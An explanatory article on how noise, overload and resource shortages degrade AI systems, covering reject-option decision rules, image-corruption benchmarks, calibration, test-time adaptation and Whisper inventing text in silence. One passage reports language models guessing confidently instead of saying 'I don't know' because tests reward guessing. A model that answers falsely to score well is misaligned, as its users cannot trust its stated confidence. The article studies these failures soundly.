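# How noise, overload and lack of resources make AI systems fail, and how a system can notice and respond

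## Three kinds of interference and the possible responses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes fail at tasks they normally do well. A program that reads road signs reliably in daylight misreads them in fog, and a booking assistant that copes with ten customers an hour mixes up orders at two hundred. Both systems still have the skill, but conditions outside the task prevent them from using it reliably. Engineers study such conditions under several names, including robustness, fault tolerance and resilience. Interference here means any condition outside a system's task that lowers its ability to act correctly. It may be noise, input overload or resource starvation.

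The harm a failure does depends largely on whether anyone notices it. In a silent failure, the system produces a wrong output or action without indicating that anything is wrong. A traffic-sign reader that goes blank in fog is a nuisance, but one that reports a limit of 80 where the sign shows 30 is dangerous because the driver has no reason to check.

### Noise, overload and starvation

Noise is unwanted variation or error in what a system receives. A driver looking through a dirty windscreen into low sun has a noisy view of the traffic lights. For an AI system, the noise may be glare, static, typing errors or a wrong result from another program. Input overload means more input, or more requests, than a system or its helpers can process properly. A receptionist with six calls on hold can hear every caller clearly but cannot serve them all. Resource starvation means too little time, memory,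 computing power, money or communication for the task, as when an exam candidate knows the last answer but has only two minutes left to write it.

Overload easily leads to a lack of resources. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of advice for engineers who run large online services, describes how this happens. When requests arrive faster than a server's processors can handle them, each one takes longer, so more are open at once. Open requests use memory, which leaves less room for storing recent results. The server then passes more work to the machines behind it, and they run short of resources too. Engineers can mistake these later shortages for the original cause.

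Noise adds to the same process, because a system has to take a second picture or do more processing when a picture is blurred, and repeat its question when a reply is garbled. This all takes time. Trying again is sensible after one error, but it does harm when every program does it at once. Google gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects the extra 100, and the programs that sent them try again a second later. The server then receives 10,200 requests, then 10,300, and spends a shrinking share of its effort on useful work.

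A system short of resources is also less able to notice trouble, because it has less left over for checking itself. *Resilience and resilient systems of artificial intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) counts limited resources among the threats to AI systems, because backup, self-diagnosis and recovery all need spare resources.

The same interference can be accidental or deliberate. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues distinguish natural perturbations, such as grain in pictures taken in poor light, from adversarial ones, which are small, calculated changes that people cannot see and that make a model err. They mention a Tesla system that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, and another that was fooled by stickers on the ground. An overload may come from a rush of genuine customers or from an attacker who floods a service with requests. A drop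 in supply voltage, which can corrupt a neural network's calculations, may also be a fault or an attack, as Moskalenko and colleagues describe. The immediate response is often the same, but an attacker can choose the worst moment, so a condition that rarely occurs by chance may still be a serious risk.

### Telling interference from other causes

A condition such as fog is interfering with a system if the system's errors stop when the condition goes away. Errors that continue on clean input with ample time have another cause.

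The failure may come from a lack of skill. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to give a prediction, describes regions of inputs where a model makes errors no matter how much data it has learned from. The measurements may not contain enough information to settle the answer, or the model may be too simple for the pattern, as when it draws a straight line between two groups whose true border is curved.

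Some interference is a lasting change in the kind of data a system receives, called drift. A spam filter trained on last year's messages does worse on this year's because the senders have changed their methods. Moskalenko and colleagues contrast drift with a "blip", a very brief change or rare event. Drift requires updating the model, while a blip requires a way to get through it, since retraining on a blip might only teach the model the disturbance. The distinction is not sharp. A scratched lens is a disturbance that lasts, and a system can't tell from one strange picture whether later ones will look the same.

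A system may also have the wrong goal. If designers reward a delivery robot only for speed, it may cut across flower beds even in good weather with a full battery.

### Detecting, estimating and choosing

To respond well to interference, a system has to detect it, estimate how it affects the system's own reliability, and then choose what to do. The second step is easy to neglect. Detecting glare is not enough to determine how far to trust a program's output, because glare that barely affects a program for following lane markings may make one for reading traffic lights unusable.

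That estimate is the system's confidence, the probability it assigns to its output being right. A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Good calibration in clear weather does not carry over to fog, because fog damages the input from which the system computes both its answer and its confidence.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for doubt. An input may be ambiguous, with two answers about equally likely, or novel, unlike anything in the training data, as when a sensor breaks. If a predictor is trained only to tell categories apart, its scores can often reveal ambiguity but carry little information about novelty. Designers can add a separate detector to filter out strange inputs before they reach the predictor. Such a detector works with any predictor and makes the reason for each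 refusal clear, but it doesn't account for the predictor's particular weaknesses, so it tends to miss some of the predictor's mistakes.

A delivery robot whose camera has misted over can respond in several ways. It can carry on if the path is wide and empty, or gather more input by taking another picture. It can simplify the task by following a kerb instead of planning a shortcut, or it can slow down. It can abstain, which means declining to answer or act, or passing the decision to someone else, in this case a remote operator. It can also pull onto the verge and stop.

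Several of these responses serve as fallbacks, which are simpler or safer behaviours that a system switches to when it can no longer do its normal task. A well-chosen series of fallbacks produces graceful degradation, in which the system loses performance gradually, starting with its least important functions, instead of failing all at once. In Google's example, an overloaded search service still gives users results, though poorer ones, by searching only the data it holds in fast memory or by ranking results with a faster, less accurate method.

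Stopping is often the cautious choice. Moskalenko and colleagues include moving to a neutral state among their design principles, because it prevents further damage until someone has diagnosed the problem. This works only if a neutral state exists. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

Stopping can also shift the load onto others. In another of Google's examples, one group of servers is handling 1,000 requests a second when a different group fails. The first group now receives 1,200, its machines run short of resources and begin to crash, and it completes well under 1,000. Restarting is also difficult. A service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second and collapsed at 11,000 will probably not recover at 9,000, because few of its servers are working. If a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

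Fallbacks can fail because they seldom run. Google warns that code nobody uses often doesn't work, and recommends regularly running a few servers near overload to exercise the fallback code.

### The cost of acting and the cost of handing over

Choosing between acting and abstaining is an old problem in statistics. Chow (1957), working on machines that recognise written characters, attached weights to errors, rejections and correct readings in order to find the best recognition system. The simplest version needs three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the system is right, *L* the loss if it acts and is wrong, and *D* the cost of handing the decision over. Acting correctly costs nothing. The expected loss from acting is then (1 − *p*)*L*, and the system should act only if

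(1 − *p*)*L* < *D*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *D*/*L*.

With *L* = 100 and *D* = 5, the system should act only above 95% confidence. At 97% it expects to lose 3 by acting, which is less than 5. At 90% it expects to lose 10 by acting, so it should hand over.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of categories. If an error has a cost of 1 and a rejection has a cost of *c*, the system should reject whenever the probability of the most likely category is at most 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *c* is 0.2, the system needs to know only whether this probability exceeds 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An inexact confidence estimate therefore does no harm if it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

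Interference can make a system act when it should hand over. Suppose an error carries a loss of 100 and a handover a loss of 5. If glare cuts the system's true reliability to 80% while its reported confidence stays at 97%, the system calculates an expected loss of 3 from acting, so it acts, although the real expected loss is 20.

| Situation | True reliability | Reported confidence | Choice | Expected loss |
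|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 97% | 97% | Act | 3 |
| Glare, honest confidence | 80% | 80% | Hand over | 5 |
| Glare, false confidence | 80% | 97% | Act | 20 |
| Weak system, honest confidence | 60% | 60% | Hand over | 5 |

The weak system in the last row is right far less often than the dazzled one, but its expected loss is only a quarter as large. As long as a system's confidence matches its reliability, its expected loss on a decision cannot exceed *D*, however poor it becomes, because it hands over whenever acting would have a higher expected loss. It may hand over so often that nobody wants to use it, but it does little damage. That limit no longer holds if the system is overconfident, while underconfidence does less harm. A system that is always right but hands over loses 5 unnecessarily, compared with 95 for one that is always wrong but acts.

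The weakness is well known in the literature on Chow's rule. The rule is optimal when the probabilities are correct, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it is no longer optimal when they contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each category. This suits a steady bias, such as constant overconfidence about one category, but fixed thresholds can't adjust to glare that comes and goes.

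The same arithmetic applies to the other responses. If taking another picture adds a loss of 1 and restores reliability to 97%, the total expected loss is 1 + 3 = 4, which is lower than the loss from handing over. If slowing down reduces the damage from an error to 20, acting at 80% also has an expected loss of 4. *D* can change too. When the only operator is busy and a delay is itself dangerous, it might rise to 30. The threshold then drops to 70%, and acting at 80% becomes better than handing over, though both options are poor.

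### Language models, agents and the context window

Many newer systems take in and produce text instead of signals from a sensor. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often parts of words; *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) puts a token at roughly four characters of English. The context window is the most tokens the model can take into account at once. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists windows of 512 tokens in 2017, 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020 and 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. It gives 1 million for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 million for Grok 4.20 by early 2026. An elaborate literary work needs only 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, according to *You don't need long context* (2026).

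An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, often through software tools, to complete a task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model inside it as a function from tokens to tokens, with no lasting memory. The surrounding software supplies the memory and tools, and it must fit everything the model needs into the window:

*C* ≥ *S* + *M* + *T* + *H* + *R*.

Here *C* is the size of the window, *S* the standing instructions, *M* stored or retrieved information, *T* the descriptions of the tools, *H* the history so far and *R* the room reserved for the answer. Only *H* keeps growing. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and *S*, *M*, *T* and *R* together take 50,000, an agent that adds 6,000 tokens at each step fills the window after 25 steps. The software must then drop something or replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction.

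A tool may return a wrong result (noise), a user may paste in more documents than fit in the context window (overload), or the model may reach its token limit before finishing an answer (lack of resources). *LLMs in Qualitative Research* notes that when a text exceeds the window, the system cuts or ignores the earlier part, and people using a chat page may not know this has happened. Quality can also decline well before the window is full, so *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes the nominal window from the effective one, which is often much smaller.

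Language models can also be falsely confident without any interference. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 a short, clear question about the date of Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that such guessing persists because of how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help the score. Wrong answers are not always random guesses, however. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points to models that repeat common human misconceptions, and to answers that are confident and false.

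Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. This applies the cost rule to exam scoring. At a threshold of 95%, the penalty is 19 points. A mistake therefore scores 20 points less than a correct answer, and abstaining scores 1 point less, the same ratio as 100 to 5.

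Without such an instruction, a model's threshold may be much lower. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates the threshold for Gemma 27B from 1,000 trials. The model's confidence predicted when it would abstain, but it was more likely to abstain than answer only when its confidence was below 38.6%. By the cost rule, that threshold would be right if handing over were about 61% as bad as a mistake, compared with 5% in the glare example.

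## Image classifiers tested on damaged pictures

An image classifier assigns each picture one label, such as "toucan" or "school bus", from a fixed list. Since the correct label for every test picture is known, researchers can damage the pictures by a set amount, run the classifier again and count the extra mistakes. They can also check whether the classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

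### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard test of this kind in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 validation pictures in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They left the training pictures unchanged. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, has 75 damaged versions of each validation picture.

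| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Dim light, random variation in light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, stretching, enlargement, file compression |

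Researchers are supposed to train their classifiers on pictures from outside the benchmark, because it measures how well a classifier handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, including spatter on the lens.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To put them on a common scale, the benchmark divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier. If *E*ₛ is the classifier's error rate at severity *s* and *A*ₛ is AlexNet's, the corruption error for one type of corruption is

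CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average corruption error over all 15 types. A relative version first subtracts each classifier's error rate on clean pictures, so it measures only the additional errors. Suppose fog raises a newer classifier's average error from 25% to 55%, and AlexNet's from 45% to 70%. The newer classifier's corruption error is 55/70, or 79%, because it makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet does. Its relative corruption error is 30/25, or 120%, because fog raised its error rate by 30 percentage points and AlexNet's by only 25.

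The results from 2019, now of historical interest, followed this pattern:

| Classifier | Error on clean pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50, a widely used network, made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more. It labelled 76.1% of clean pictures correctly. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C's corrupted pictures was 39.2%, according to Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. Larger networks that combine features from many layers or parallel paths did better, and they improved more in robustness than in accuracy on clean pictures.

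Even tiny changes to a picture could alter a classifier's answer. In a companion test, Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the picture was gradually rescaled, a smaller network, ResNet-18, labelled neighbouring frames differently 15.6% of the time.

### Why noise that people barely notice causes errors

Part of the explanation is that these classifiers rely heavily on fine texture, while people rely mostly on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and their co-workers (2018) combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the result an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. Texture consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels. Noise adds random differences of the same size and blur removes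 the real ones, but the animal's outline remains visible in both cases.

Teaching a network to use shape instead of texture reduces its errors on damaged pictures but leaves most of them, which suggests that texture is only part of the explanation. Geirhos and his co-workers did this by repainting the training pictures in different artistic styles, which makes texture a poor guide to the label. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures had an mCE of 69.3%, down from 76.7%.

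Another cause lies inside the network, which has many layers, each producing a set of numbers, called features, for the next. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. During training, the network calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of pictures. After training, it uses fixed values from the training data.

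Those fixed values are wrong for damaged pictures. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs, and noise raises the mean to 4. The network still subtracts 2 and divides by 1, so a typical value comes out as 2 instead of 0. Every later layer then receives an unusually strong signal for this feature, whatever the picture shows. Schneider and colleagues tested this explanation by correcting only the means and standard deviations, and ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. However, networks without batch normalisation also fail on damaged pictures. A ResNet-50 that normalises each picture separately had an mCE of 72.4%, so shifted statistics are only part of the cause.

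The shift also serves as a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between the features' statistics on clean and damaged pictures, and found that it tracked the error rate. Within a single type of corruption, they could estimate accuracy to within about 1 or 2 percentage points. When they estimated it from a different corruption in the same group, they were typically off by 5 to 15 points. An engineer could use this measure to detect that something has changed, but would need to know the type of damage to judge how far to trust the classifier's answers.

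### Confidence on damaged pictures

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether a classifier's confidence falls as damage to the pictures makes it less accurate (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, 2019). They trained networks on clean pictures from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, then tested them on pictures with 16 types of corruption at five intensities.

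Their main measure of calibration was the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in group *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 100 noisy pictures. It gives 50 of its answers with 97% confidence, and 35 of them (70%) are right. It gives the other 50 with 60% confidence, and 25 (50%) are right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.185.

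A classifier can have a low ECE and still not be useful. For example, if 1,000 labels are equally common, a classifier that gives each label a probability of 0.1%, whatever the picture shows, is perfectly calibrated.

Ovadia and colleagues compared an unmodified network with several methods for making its confidence more reliable. Temperature scaling divides the network's internal scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on clean pictures. Dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the answers. An ensemble averages the answers of separately trained networks, and this experiment used ten.

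| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

These figures summarise the corrupted versions of each dataset, a quarter of which had an ECE above the upper quartile. Calibration worsened with every method as the damage increased. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly damaged pictures but much less well on badly damaged ones. In a separate test on advertising data, it gave worse probability estimates than no correction.

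Ensembles performed best under heavy damage. Networks that give the same answer for a clear picture often give different answers for a strange one, and averaging those answers lowers the ensemble's confidence. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under moderate or heavy damage, so size alone does not explain the advantage. Ten networks need about ten times the computing and storage of one, though Ovadia and colleagues found that five give most of the benefit.

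### Training on varied damage

The most direct remedy is to include damaged pictures in the training data, but a network can memorise the particular damage in them. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) describes earlier findings that training with Gaussian noise makes a network better at handling that noise but worse at handling fog and low contrast.

*AugMix* (2019) describes a method that produces more varied training pictures. The software alters a photograph with several short chains of simple, randomly chosen operations, such as a small rotation followed by a change of colour, then blends the results into one picture using a weighted average. Blending several short chains keeps the picture close to the original while still varying it a great deal, whereas a single long chain soon makes it unrecognisable.

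During AugMix training, the network makes predictions for different versions of the same photograph. A penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much these predictions differ and is zero when they are identical. Training therefore rewards the network both for giving the right label and for keeping its answer stable. The extra computation happens only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before. In a comparison by Schneider and colleagues, AugMix reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 65.3%, and adding another augmentation method, DeepAugment, reduced it to 53.6%.

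### Re-estimating the statistics

A network can also correct its normalisation after deployment, as Schneider and colleagues did in the experiment on shifted statistics. It needs some of the incoming pictures but not their labels. The software passes a batch of *n* pictures through the network, calculates the mean of each feature on that batch, and combines it with the stored mean:

new mean = *N*/(*N* + *n*) × stored mean + *n*/(*N* + *n*) × batch mean.

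It treats the variance the same way. The number *N* sets how much weight the old statistics keep. With *N* = 16, one new picture counts for 1/17 of the result, or about 6%, and 16 new pictures count for half. This guards against relying too much on a few unusual pictures.

| Training method for ResNet-50 | mCE, stored statistics | mCE, adapted to 8 pictures | mCE, adapted to thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
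| Ordinary | 76.7% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
| AugMix | 65.3% | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6% | 48.4% | 45.4% |

The gains add to those from training on varied damage. Even a single picture lowered the ordinary network's error score to 71.4%, as long as the old statistics still carried most of the weight. Without them, the network needed about eight pictures to match its original performance.

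Schneider and colleagues argue that many real systems can use this method, because the same disturbance affects many pictures in a row. A car in a hailstorm, for example, receives thousands of frames with the same kind of damage. But the benefit disappeared for networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. With adaptation, the mCE of the largest of these networks rose from 45.7% to 47.3%.

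### Adapting at run time with Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went further and let the network change some of its learned parameters while in use. Since no correct labels are available, Tent relies on entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the possible labels:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of label *c*. With two labels, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Wang and colleagues found that heavier corruption raised entropy, and that predictions with low entropy were more often right. They therefore adjusted the network to make its entropy lower.

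Tent discards the stored normalisation statistics and calculates new ones for each batch. After making its predictions, it works out how a small change in each feature's scale and offset would alter the entropy of its predictions, then adjusts both to reduce it. The new values apply from the next batch onwards. The scales and offsets make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and Tent leaves the rest unchanged to avoid damaging what the network has learned.

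With Tent, ResNet-50 had an average error rate of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% when Wang and colleagues re-estimated only the statistics. These are plain error rates, so they can't be compared with mCE. Tent also beat a network trained on specially designed noise on every type of corruption except noise.

Tent can make a network worse because it trains the network to be more certain of its own guesses. This reinforces correct answers if most of the guesses are right, but otherwise it reinforces mistakes. A network trained on handwritten digits mislabelled 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised its error rate to 79.8%.

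### How adaptation collapses

A classifier can reduce the entropy of its prediction for a single picture to zero by putting all the probability on the label it already ranks first, but this doesn't make the answer more accurate. Tent avoids this problem by optimising many predictions together with shared parameters. As the batch shrinks, that protection weakens and the batch statistics become less reliable. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three adaptation methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. Tent gave the largest average benefit, but its accuracy did not rise steadily with batch size. Memory limits or the need for quick answers often determine the batch size, so a shortage of resources can make adaptation to noise less reliable.

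Batches that mix types of damage cause a different problem. If a feature averages 6 in fog and 2 in the dark, a batch with equal numbers of both averages 4, which is wrong for both types. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that a batch of 64 works well for one type of damage but not for a mixture. Larger batches help, but still do worse than adapting to each type separately. The paper recommends networks that normalise each picture by itself.

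In a full collapse, the network's confidence keeps rising while its answers become worthless. Before Tent runs, high entropy is a warning sign of damaged input, but Tent lowers entropy whether or not the answers improve. Anyone monitoring only the network's confidence would then conclude that it had recovered.

Later methods add safeguards. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) introduces SAR, which does not learn from pictures whose predictions have too high an entropy. It also favours parameter values for which entropy stays low even if the values shift a little, so one bad update does less harm. SAR keeps a running average of the entropy, and if this falls below a set floor, it treats the extreme certainty as a sign of collapse and restores the original parameters. The reset requires only enough extra memory to keep a copy of the original values.

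These safeguards are not always enough. In one demanding comparison in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), Tent averaged about 1% accuracy, SAR averaged about 13%, and four other methods that build on the same idea ranged from about 11% to 27%. A new method, OriTTA, averaged about 41%. An engineer who uses run-time adaptation therefore needs an independent check, such as a few pictures with known labels, and a way to restore the original network.

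### Current vision and vision-language models

On ImageNet-C, most of the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy has closed. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network with 7 billion parameters, trained on unlabelled pictures. With a simple classifier on top, it has a clean accuracy of 88.4% and a corruption score of 19.6, where lower is better. Whether that score is an mCE or a plain error rate, it is between a quarter and a third of ResNet-50's. By a rough calculation, corruption lowers the network's accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, compared with 37 for ResNet-50.

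Clean accuracy is still a poor guide to robustness. SigLIP 2, another recent network in the same comparison, is slightly more accurate on clean pictures, at 89.1%, but has a corruption score of 30.0. No classifier could reach a perfect score, because damage at the highest severity often hides the object altogether. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out that severity for this reason. Modern networks' enormous training sets may also include blurred and compressed pictures, in which case ImageNet-C no longer tests these networks on unfamiliar damage. *LAION-C* (2025) provides a separate benchmark for models trained on web-scale data.

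Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have more uneven weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models of 4 to 30 billion parameters with 49 types of alteration. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend strongly on the picture, the nine models in the main comparison scored between 85% and 91% with undamaged pictures. For most of them, at least two-thirds of the mild corruptions lowered accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point. A severe loss of brightness reduced it by only 1.6 points on average, but mild frosted-glass blur reduced it by 8.1 and turning the picture upside down by 10.3. The worst distortions reduced it by up to 34 points.

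Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how these models process pictures. Most divide a picture into small square patches, and distortions that rearrange detail within and between patches may disrupt the models more than an even change in brightness does. So people judging damage by eye would miss some of the most harmful cases. The test did not include the largest commercial models, which may behave differently.

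Models' confidence estimates have improved less than their accuracy. *CRS-Bench* (2026) finds that some networks for medical pictures can still rank cases correctly after corruption while their probabilities become unreliable. On photographs of the retina, corruption raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of one model, LLaVA-Med, by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. On chest X-rays, the increase never exceeded 0.038. Recalibration reduced the ECE by 54% to 77% in the paper's main tests, though it cannot restore information that the network has lost. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) found that GPT-4V, a commercial vision-language model, was also mostly overconfident when asked to state its confidence about corrupted pictures.

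Image corruption can make a model less reliable without lowering its accuracy. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models and found that mild corruption sometimes increased the number of correct answers. Some of the gain came from unstable changes that happened to turn wrong answers into right ones, while the probabilities behind the answers became less reliable.

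## A speech recogniser that invents words in silence

An image classifier has to choose one of its labels even when damage hides the object, but a speech recogniser can correctly leave the transcript empty when a recording contains no speech. Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, often produces sentences instead. It is still widely used, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, large-v3.

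### From sound to text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of recordings and their transcripts from the internet. Whisper splits a recording into 30-second windows and turns each one into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is in 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder network converts the chart into numbers that describe the sound. A decoder network then produces the transcript one token at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's numbers and the text so far, which can include the previous window's transcript, to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

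The decoder is therefore a language model with sound as an extra input. If a passing lorry drowns out a word, the surrounding text often makes it clear. Radford and colleagues suspect that this is partly why Whisper copes well with noise. In their test with pub noise, Whisper made fewer errors than the 14 models they compared it with when the speech was less than ten times as powerful as the noise. But when there is no speech, only the patterns of the training transcripts determine the text. An early version often added speakers' names because many of those transcripts included them, even though the sound rarely revealed who was speaking.

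Whisper has a way to mark silence. Its training data included some of the windows without speech from the recordings, and the model learned to predict a special no-speech marker for them. In use, the software reads the probability of this marker but usually lets the decoder produce text anyway. It also suppresses blank outputs by default, according to a copy of the decoding code at My Interview Practice.

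### *Careless Whisper* and speakers with aphasia

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper service on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were controls. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of sound into 13,140 roughly sentence-length segments and ran them through Whisper once in April 2023 and again in May. They looked for segments whose two Whisper transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the human transcript, then checked these by hand.

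They confirmed invented passages in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Over the two runs, these segments produced 312 transcripts with inventions, and 38% of those transcripts contained something harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false signs of authority, such as web links or thanks to viewers, in 8%. One speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added a passage about a "terror knife" and several killings. A reader can guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but these failures are silent because an invented sentence after an accurate one gives no such clue.

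The recogniser invented words in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The difference persisted when the researchers matched the groups for age, gender, education and other characteristics. Pauses are a plausible reason, since 41% of the average aphasia segment contained no voice or only a very weak one, compared with 15% in the control group. The direct evidence for this is weaker. Among speakers with aphasia, the share without voice averaged 42.4% in segments with invented words and 40.6% in the others. In the paper's statistical model, raising that share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented words by only about 1.3.

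These results predate an update that OpenAI made to Whisper in late November 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December, Whisper still invented words in only 12 of the 187 segments. They found no inventions when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured the other services, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed.

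### Later tests on sound without speech

Later researchers used recordings with no speech, so any words in the transcript had to be invented. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 300,000 such clips for *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) used recordings of city sounds, such as air conditioners and street music, in *Calm-Whisper*. Zolkepli used silence with a faint background hiss, as well as music and other sounds. All three tested large-v3.

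| Test | Clips | What counted as an invention | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317, mostly everyday sounds | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,732 city sounds | Any text | 99.97% |
| Zolkepli | 42 of silence | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 everyday sounds | Words | 89.9% |

The counting rule explains part of the spread, but the language setting also differed. Barański and colleagues set it to English, while Zolkepli let the model choose.

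The inventions are repetitive. In the test by Barański and colleagues, "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of them, and credits for volunteer subtitlers also appeared, which suggests that the training data included video subtitles. When the researchers cut or extended 200 sounds, Whisper produced text for 52% of the 1-second versions, 12% of the 10-second versions and 62% of the 30-second versions. The same sound often led to different text at different lengths.

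Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the decoder. Each of its layers has 20 attention heads, components that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. They switched off one numbered head at a time and measured the rate of inventions. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced the rate from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.1% to 3.6%. They then switched these heads back on and retrained only them on 105 hours of sound without speech, with empty transcripts as the correct answers. The rate of inventions fell to 15.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on speech. Retraining the whole decoder in this way nearly eliminated inventions, but the model could no longer transcribe speech.

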